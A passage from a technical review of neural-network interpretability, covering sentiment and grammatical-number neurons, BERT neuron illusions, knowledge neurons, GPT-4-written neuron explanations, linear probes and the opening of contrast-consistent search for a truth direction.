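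These results overturn the claim that nearly all the information about sentiment sits in one unit. The claim that the neuron detects sentiment still holds, since the neuron alone classifies between 84% and 92% of the reviews correctly. Similar units also appeared in other training runs. Donnelly and Roegiest trained the model again and found one with the opposite sign, high for unfavourable reviews and low for favourable ones, as a team at the chip company Nvidia had in its own reproduction. The sign makes no difference, because later weights can reverse it.

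A further experiment showed a weakness in recording the units' values after the last character, as Radford and colleagues had done. They had already suspected that these values reflect the last few sentences more than the whole document. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about what it would score by calling every review favourable. Adding "Terrible" to the customer reviews lowered accuracy to 48.01%. One extra word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten extra positive words lowered accuracy to 50.30%.

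Averaging each unit's values over the whole review largely solved the problem. Accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word added, though on unaltered reviews it was nearly four points lower with averaged values than with final ones. Since the classifier used every unit, the experiment doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron. But Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, so it should respond to a final "Wonderful". "Sentiment of the text just read" is therefore probably a more accurate label than "sentiment of the review".

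Deleting a unit from the classifier's inputs doesn't alter the language model, which has already processed the text with the neuron in place. The deletion therefore shows where a classifier can find information about sentiment, but not whether the language model uses it. The selectivity scores of Morcos and colleagues had the same limitation for image units. No independent team seems to have published an ablation of the language model itself, so the causal claim still rests on the samples from 2017.

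### Units for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) first ablated units to find the important ones and then examined what those units represented. They used an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 cells, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on subject-verb agreement. In "The boy near the cars greets", for example, the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. The model passes if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so guessing scores 50%.

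The team set each of the 1,300 cells to zero in turn and tested the model on 600 sentences of each type. Two cells, 776 and 988, stood out.

| Example | All cells | Without cell 776 | Without cell 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
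| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than 10%. Without cell 776, the model does no better than chance when the subject is plural and the noun in between is singular, and the same happens without cell 988 when the subject is singular and the noun in between is plural. No other cell consistently had an effect of this size. The losses are also far too large to have arisen by chance, even as the two worst of 1,300 results.

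After finding the cells, Lakretz and colleagues tracked the cells' gates through the sentences. The input gate *i* opens at the subject, so the cell stores the subject's number. The input gate then mostly closes while the forget gate *f* stays high, which keeps "car" or "cars" from overwriting the stored value before the verb. The weights from each cell to the output also fall into two groups, one for singular verbs and one for plural verbs. Someone designing the cells by hand for this task would arrange them this way, and the arrangement explains why each cell matters for only one kind of subject.

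Neither cell matters when the verb immediately follows the subject, because other cells also carry number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten that track the number of the most recent noun. Removing these ten made the model worse at such simple sentences than removing random groups of ten did. But they can't help with "the boy near the cars", because they have switched to plural by the time the verb arrives. The claim that only two cells carry number is therefore false in general, and only approximately true when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The researchers made this narrower claim from the start.

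They also reported a "syntax" cell, number 1150, which stays active between a subject and its verb and seems to control when the two number cells hold their values. The evidence for this cell is less direct. Its connections to the gates of the number cells are exceptionally strong and have the right signs for this role. Removing a group of syntax cells reduced agreement accuracy more than removing random groups did in most of the difficult conditions, but removing cell 1150 alone did not reduce the model's accuracy to chance.

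According to a footnote, the main findings also appeared in models with other starting weights and settings. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this more thoroughly in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, using one existing Italian model and 19 new ones that differed only in their starting weights. They ranked each model's 1,300 cells by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed the top one, the top two and so on. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb, removing fewer than four cells reduced every model to chance accuracy. Removing more cells lowered average accuracy to about 10%, because the models then chose the singular verb almost every time.

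In 19 of the 20 models, the most important cell stored grammatical number the same way as the English cells. But seven of those models used one cell for both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other, instead of a separate cell for each. The Italian models also relied on these cells mainly for plurals and treated singular as the default. A general claim that models have a "singular unit" and a "plural unit" would therefore be too specific, but the claim that very few cells carry number over a distance has held up. Similar cells stored grammatical gender, and removing three of them lowered accuracy almost to chance.

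The follow-up also tested the prediction that, if so few cells carry grammatical number, the model should fail when it has to store the number of two subjects at once. In "The son that the girls near the father love avoids the farmer", the cells are already storing the singular of "son" when "girls" arrives, so the model should get "avoids" right and "love" wrong. The results matched the prediction. When the two subjects differed in number, the model did worse than chance on the inner verb. Sixty-one Italian students also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they did better than chance.

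This is one of the few claims about single units that have led to a correct prediction about a new kind of sentence. It predicted a failure, which a loose description of the cells would not have done. The main reservation is that the replication isn't independent, because four of the researchers worked on both studies.

### A direction for sentiment in transformers

Most language models today are transformers, which have no memory cells. For each word or word fragment, a transformer keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction, instead of a single neuron, in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small models.

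They wrote simple reviews from a template ("I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it") and recorded the activations at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average activations for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and it was at most 0.02 for a random direction.

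To test detection, they ran ordinary web text through this model and took the words with the top and bottom 0.1% of scores on each direction. Judged against GPT-4's labels, the directions classified between 78% and 89% of these words correctly. This is closer to a top-response claim than to a detector claim, since the accuracy figures leave out 99.8% of the words. Most words in the middle were neutral, as one would expect from a sentiment direction.

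Tigges and colleagues tested the causal claim by taking pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and, in one layer, replacing one phrase's score on the direction with the other's. In a Pythia model, swapping scores on the best direction reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The best direction came from a method that searches for the largest effect on the model's answers, but the search used only the template reviews, which makes its success on real phrases more convincing. The other four directions reversed only 12% to 17% of the answers, so similar directions can differ greatly in their effects.

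The ablation results are stronger. In the published version of *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the direction from a larger Pythia model at every word and in every layer by replacing the score with its average. They used only SST reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. (The 2023 version gives the same loss as 76% of the accuracy above chance.) Because they had left out the model's mistakes, any disturbance could only lower accuracy, but removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction lowered accuracy on 2,000 longer IMDB reviews from 100% to 57%.

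Unlike Donnelly and Roegiest, Tigges and colleagues altered the language model itself and scored its own answers, so their results directly support the causal claim. The results don't show that the model relies on this direction alone, since it still did better than guessing with the direction removed. They also found that much of the sentiment information passes through punctuation. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, and replacing all the activations at commas with their averages lowered it by 19, so this one direction accounts for nearly everything the commas contribute to the task.

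### The valence axis of 2026

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) tested a related direction in newer models. Radwan wrote about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, such as anger, joy and a neutral baseline, and averaged the activations within each category. The "valence axis", which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, is the direction along which the nine averages differ most. Finding it requires no sentences labelled positive or negative. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the positive sentence scores higher on this axis in 77% of pairs of one positive and one negative SST sentence, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences.

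Radwan then removed the axis throughout three models, and did the same with three random directions in each.

| Model | Accuracy before | After removing the axis | Loss from the axis | Average loss from a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 15.8 points | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 37.2 points | 0.08 points |

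The valence axis clearly matters more than a random direction in all three models, but random directions are a lenient baseline. Radwan matched them to the axis in length, but a direction's length makes no difference when it is removed. The effect depends on how much the activations vary along the direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, they vary little along a typical random direction, so removing one takes away very little. A harder test would remove directions that are unrelated to sentiment but along which the activations vary as much as they do along the valence axis.

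A second problem is that these figures come from a classifier, not from the models' own answers. Radwan trained the classifier on each model's normal activations and didn't retrain it after removing the axis. Suppose positive sentences score 11 on the axis and negative ones 9, while another direction gives 1 and −1. A classifier that adds the two scores and answers "positive" above 10 is always right, because the totals are 12 and 8. Removing the axis sets its score to 0, so the totals become 1 and −1. The classifier then labels every sentence negative and its accuracy falls to 50%, even though the second direction still separates the sentences perfectly. Tigges and colleagues instead replaced the axis score with its average. In this example the average is 10, so the totals would be 11 and 9 and accuracy would not fall.

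A similar effect could explain part of the fall to 50.5% in Qwen3-8B. The steering results give another reason for doubt. Adding the axis to the activations shifted the tone of what Llama and Mistral models wrote, with correlations of up to 0.45 between the amount added and the tone, but had no detectable effect on Qwen models. Yet removing the axis caused the largest loss in a Qwen model. Radwan does not claim that the axis is the only cause of sentiment classification. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removal and steering both had an effect, with a loss of 5.5 points and a correlation of 0.37, which suggests a real but modest causal role.

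## Neurons in transformer language models, 2021 to 2026

Researchers use "neuron" to mean either a single position in the residual stream's list of numbers or a unit of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network inside each transformer layer. The MLP computes thousands of weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, applies an activation function to each sum separately and adds a combination of the results back to the stream. If single neurons are special because of activation functions, as seems likely for image networks, MLP neurons are more likely than positions in the stream to have a clear meaning. However, the best-known negative result about language neurons concerns positions in the stream.

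### Neuron 221 of BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. The model adds a marker at the start of every sentence, and researchers often use the 768 numbers its final layer produces for this marker as a summary of the sentence. The team treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

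The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed by dataset. In questions from Quora, they asked what particular songs mean. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have concluded with some confidence that the neuron responded to the pattern found there.

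Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences to find out how common this is. They did not know whether a set contained top-activating sentences or randomly chosen ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
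| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Szegedy and colleagues had said much the same about image networks in 2013, after judging a few rows of pictures by eye. The BERT result is better evidence because the annotation was blind and the random draws show how often people see patterns that aren't there. But the samples are small, so an advantage for neurons of ten or fifteen percentage points could have gone undetected. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

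Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this geometrically. BERT places similar sentences close together, and it places the four collections in separate regions, which a simple linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy. If the sentences were points on a map, the neuron would measure how far east each one lies. The easternmost Quora questions may sit in a northern cluster about songs, and the easternmost Wikipedia entries in a southern cluster of sentences that begin with dates. Both lists look coherent because neighbours on the map resemble each other. But moving east from an arbitrary point doesn't lead towards songs or dates, so the neuron encodes neither.

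A few unusual sentences also dominated the lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all the top places. Removing these outliers didn't eliminate the illusion. Some patterns probably came from the annotators, whose individual averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

However, some of these neurons do track a general property of sentences, one that nobody would guess from the top ten. The team sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted 915 common words in each group. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, in all four collections, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as activation rose. Chance would produce practically no such pairs. The words were mostly ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "are".

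For these neurons, a claim about which sentences produce the strongest responses holds only for the collection those sentences came from, and a claim that the neuron detects a particular concept fails if it is based on those sentences alone. The study provides much less evidence about MLP neurons. It tested positions in the final sentence vector, and because no activation function acts on each position separately, there was little reason to expect these positions to do better than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked informally at two earlier layers and thought the illusion occurred there too, but they didn't annotate those layers.

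In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tried to adapt feature visualization to BERT by computing, for each of 924 neurons, an artificial "word" that activated it as strongly as possible. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron produced 1.3, about 3% as much. The artificial words also didn't resemble real ones. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.12, less than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues conclude that naming a neuron after a word misrepresents what it encodes. The 3% figure is weak support for that, since BERT never receives such inputs, and the experiments on image networks showed that extreme synthetic inputs can be a poor guide to normal behaviour. It is better evidence that feature visualization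 doesn't carry over easily to text.

### Knowledge neurons

In the same month as the BERT study, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a far more ambitious claim about BERT's MLP neurons. They looked for the neurons that let the model complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ...", and scored each neuron by

score = *w* ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*w*) dα,

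where *w* is the neuron's activation and *P*(*v*) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value *v* and the rest of the network is left alone. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron rises from 0 to *w*, so the score equals *P*(*w*) − *P*(0). If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.15.

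A neuron might score well because of the wording of one sentence, so Dai and colleagues tested each fact with about nine differently worded sentences. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. The number is small partly because they adjusted the definition of "most" until the average lay between two and five.

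Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, for example from 0.60 to 0.43, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons picked only for high activation changed the probability by less than 2%. The rise is more informative than the drop, which is partly built into the method because neurons are selected by how much zeroing them lowers the probability.

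They also tested the neurons on text from the web. For a fact such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, the average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both places, with "Dublin" blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only Ireland, with a random word blanked out. This supports the claim that the neurons detect something, but not necessarily that they detect individual facts. A neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a city would produce the same contrast. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, did share 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts of different kinds.

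Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts in BERT by editing the outgoing weights of about four neurons. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never did when they edited random neurons. Deleting the outgoing weights of 20 neurons associated with places of birth roughly doubled the model's perplexity on such facts, from 1,450 to 2,996, and raised it by only 1.1% on other kinds of fact. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so the starting value of 1,450 means BERT was already poor at predicting places of birth.

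Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In phrases such as "those horses", BERT has to predict "those" rather than "that". They found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that", in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not used. This is good evidence that the neuron has a causal role in grammatical number.

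But zeroing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but can also come before singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons store "token expression patterns", which reflect the words that tend to occur together. The edits also rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected test, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which 1.7% to 47.9% of knowledge-neuron edits succeeded, depending on the model and dataset.

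The score only measures which neurons raise the probability of a given word, so finding grammar neurons with this method doesn't show that the fact neurons are spurious. It is also unsurprising that most answers survived, since BERT may give the right word a hundred times the probability of the wrong one, and a loss of 29% leaves it far ahead. But the results do count against the idea that these neurons store a fact, because the model usually still gives the right answer without them. Niu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a newer method that edits the weights of a whole MLP. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The narrower claim that remains is that a few neurons can shift the probability of an answer but don't store the fact.

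### Explanations written by GPT-4

Inspecting neurons by hand is too slow for large models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads the five excerpts of text that activate the neuron most, together with the activations, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week".
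2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 reads only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation at each word of ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.
3. **Score.** The correlation between predicted and real activations is the explanation's score, with 1 for a perfect match.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. It called most of those neurons "not very interesting", and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI claimed only that the best explanations account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. It also cautioned that the explanations describe correlations and could do very badly on unfamiliar text.

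Later that year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fit the explanation and sentences containing words that activate the neuron. Only 64% of the words that fit the explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit the explanation. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

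The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. Many of the stray activations may be weak, in which case the explanations could still be right about the strong ones. But even the neurons with the best explanations are unreliable detectors of the concepts GPT-4 named. The explanations were still better than chance. They scored 0.56 on a measure that combines the two error rates, while explanations paired with random neurons scored 0. The advantage nearly disappeared for groups of neurons. A probe that used 16 neurons with similar explanations scored 0.73, and one that used 16 random neurons from a layer scored 0.69. As with sentiment in the 2017 review model, information about a concept seems to be spread widely enough that a modest random sample of neurons contains most of it.

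Huang and colleagues then tested the causal claim by swapping activations between sentences. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, giving those neurons their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, starting with the neurons whose explanations best matched the concept. On most tasks, the swaps worked about as often as swapping random neurons. For numbers, neurons picked by their explanations did somewhat better than random ones, but far worse than neurons picked by how closely their activations tracked the concept. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by that measure had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. They found no single neuron whose swap changed the answer on any task.

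Bills and colleagues hadn't claimed that their explanations identify causes, so the swaps don't refute them. But the swaps do mean that choosing neurons by these explanations would be of little help in editing a model. The original claim about top responses still holds for a small fraction of neurons, but no stronger interpretation of it does.

### Why the scores were too generous

Huang and colleagues describe how a bad explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but this can lower the score only if one of the ten excerpts contains "2001". Five of them are the neuron's top excerpts, which all contain "2000", and the other five are random. If 1% of ordinary excerpts mention 2001, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the random excerpts does. Otherwise, the explanation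 can get a perfect score.

In their 2025 study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured the same weakness by corrupting correct labels to see which scores would fall. When they made a label too broad, the correlation over an unbiased sample of inputs fell in 99.9% of cases. The correlation over a mixture of top and random inputs, the kind of sample Bills and colleagues used, fell in only 60%. The mixture had 25 random inputs, so if a concept and a mistake in its label each appeared in 1% of inputs, the mistake would enter the sample only about 22% of the time.

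They also compared the scores on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 means every correct explanation outranks every incorrect one, correlation over unbiased samples reached 0.88, the best result of any method, and correlation over mixed samples reached 0.66. The problem is therefore mainly the choice of examples, which researchers could fix without a new formula. But because most neurons respond rarely, an unbiased sample has to be large to include enough activations, and having GPT-4 simulate all of it is expensive.

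### A neuron for French, and neurons that recur

Some claims about MLP neurons have fared better. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes to recognise a chosen concept from only one neuron or a handful. They found a neuron in a small Pythia model that responds to French text and little else, and when they zeroed it, the model got worse at predicting French. They judged their neurons on labelled text with a score that counts both false positives and false negatives, which is one of the five methods that passed the checks of Oikarinen and colleagues.

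The discoverers ran those tests themselves, but the tests support both a detector claim and a causal claim, and few findings about single neurons have support for both. A neuron for French is also much easier to check than a neuron for irony would be, because software can label the language of any amount of text almost without error, and a passage in French contains hundreds of words on which the neuron should be active.

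*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, examined whether the same neurons recur in models trained from different random weights. The team recorded activations over 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) in five GPT-2 models and found that 1% to 5% of neurons responded to the same text in all of them. A name given to an arbitrary neuron in one model, even if accurate, is therefore unlikely to apply to any neuron in another. The neurons that did recur usually had a clear interpretation, so they may be the ones most worth naming.

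### The neuron basis in 2026

By 2024, most interpretability researchers had turned from neurons to directions, especially those learned by sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, they looked for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. To test a set, they replaced every other neuron's activation with its average and checked how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also replaced only the chosen neurons' activations with their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

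About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed for the same task. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. Researchers had often measured the MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together, and circuits built from those measurements are about 100 times larger. They had also estimated each neuron's importance with a noisier method. The first reason fits the evidence from image networks, because the activation function acts on the neurons before they are mixed.

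A set of 200 neurons is much larger than the two LSTM cells that carried grammatical number over a distance in the 2019 study, although the model is also far larger and the tasks differ. The result supports the claim that a small group of neurons can have a causal role in a task. It doesn't establish whether each neuron responds to only one concept, since any of the 200 may also respond to unrelated text.

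Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 important neurons for this question. They chose 23 of these that had meaningful machine-written descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Because they chose the neurons by their descriptions, the groups look tidier than the whole circuit, most of which remains unexplained.

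Arora and colleagues tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions of this type. Changing only that neuron's activation made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of them. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such an effect in GPT-2 XL. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues searched for neurons that matter to the answer before reading their descriptions, whereas Huang and colleagues chose neurons by their descriptions. The description of this neuron is also only partly right about its role. It mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals, which is where the neuron is active, but omits that the neuron pushes the model to name a capital.

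### What a calibrated reading requires

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes that researchers report four things before saying that a neuron responds to a concept. The first three are a description of the inputs and how often each kind occurs, a measure of how much the result changes with a fresh sample, and evidence that the result comes from the model and not from the method. The fourth, for comparisons between stages of training, is the smallest change the method can detect.

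Wilam applied this to 188 elements of the programming language Python in a code model, OpenCoder-1.5B. For the "for" loop, a program generates short pieces of code in three sets. Set A contains real loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, for example inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. Names, nesting and surrounding statements vary at the rates found in public code. A neuron's score is

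(average over A − average over B) / (its usual spread on C).

If a neuron averages 4.5 on loops and 3.5 on the bare word, and its activation usually varies by about 0.5, it scores 2. Subtracting B removes the response to the word itself, which a list of top-activating examples can't do. Dividing by the spread makes neurons comparable. (The full method takes the spread separately for different kinds of position in the code.)

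Wilam then generated sets A and B a second time, and the two lists of scores had a median cosine similarity of 0.986. Shuffling the labels of A and B gave the scores expected by chance. The real scores were typically about ten times larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. In an untrained network, the two lists still had a similarity of about 0.71, so a fair amount of the agreement comes from the prompts and the network's design.

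The 5% of neurons with the highest scores (7,373 neurons) count as the "carriers" of an element. Wilam zeroed the carriers for 16 elements after which the grammar fixes the next token. For 14 of the 16 elements, this worsened the model's predictions more than zeroing random sets of the same size. The most extreme case was "try", where the typical probability of the right next token fell from about 92% to less than 1%. Random sets are a lenient baseline here too, because carriers are by definition neurons that respond strongly at these places, and zeroing a strongly active neuron disturbs the network more.

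The carriers for "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension, a compact way of building lists, overlapped by about 26%, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% between two samples of the same element. It would therefore be wrong to call them "for neurons". "Loop neurons" would also be wrong, because the carriers for indented and unindented loops, which are different tokens in the model, overlapped by only 49%. Wilam doesn't claim that any one neuron stands for a concept.

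The results also depend on the mix of code. When Wilam re-weighted the same prompts to reflect a different mix of surroundings, the typical profile shifted 2.3 times as far as it did when the prompts were regenerated. Only 4 of the 188 profiles stayed within the range of shifts seen with regenerated prompts. These shifts are much milder than those of neuron 221, whose apparent meaning changed completely between collections, but they have the same cause. A larger sample of the same code would not remove them.

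## Probes and the search for a truth direction, 2018 to 2026

Researchers build a probe by choosing a concept and training a classifier to detect it in a layer's activations, rather than by picking a neuron and working out what it represents. Because the classifier can combine every neuron in the layer, it can find concepts that no single neuron represents.

### How a probe yields a direction

A linear probe computes

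*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight per neuron, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for examples with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The trained weights *w* are the direction, and *w* · *h* is the score on it. For example, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, activations of (1.5, 0.5) score 2.5, so *p* = σ(2.5 − 1) = σ(1.5) = 0.82.

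This procedure does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so high accuracy on new examples supports a detector claim but not a causal one.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "ran" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

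| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task and over 20 points more accurate on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

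A high score on random tags shows only that a probe could have memorised the real ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the random-tag control is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so pure memorisation works best there.

Researchers still test probes against controls suited to their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. To account for this, the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28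 in the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's last layer to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a baseline, they instead removed the same number of random directions.

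| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

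BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, so BERT's predictions depend on that information. A probe could also read phrase boundaries easily, with accuracy about 25 percentage points above always guessing the most common label, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy.

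Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a probe can succeed on information the last step doesn't need. BERT may have used that information in earlier layers. The task also matters, because BERT could see the word it had to predict in this test. When the word was hidden, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, which suggests that BERT used the information about phrase ends slightly.

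### A truth direction without labels

Probing for truth is more ambitious than probing for parts of speech. If a language model has an internal record of whether a statement is true, a probe might reveal it even when the model writes something false. Such a probe would be most useful for questions whose answers people don't know, but for those questions people can't supply the true-or-false labels normally used to train one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels.

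The method answers every question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for each version. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the final word itself doesn't give the two groups away. A probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

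loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, because exactly one version is true. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the term equals (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. This term alone would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time. The second term penalises that, since it equals 0.25 for two answers of 0.5, 0.04 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 for 1 and 0.

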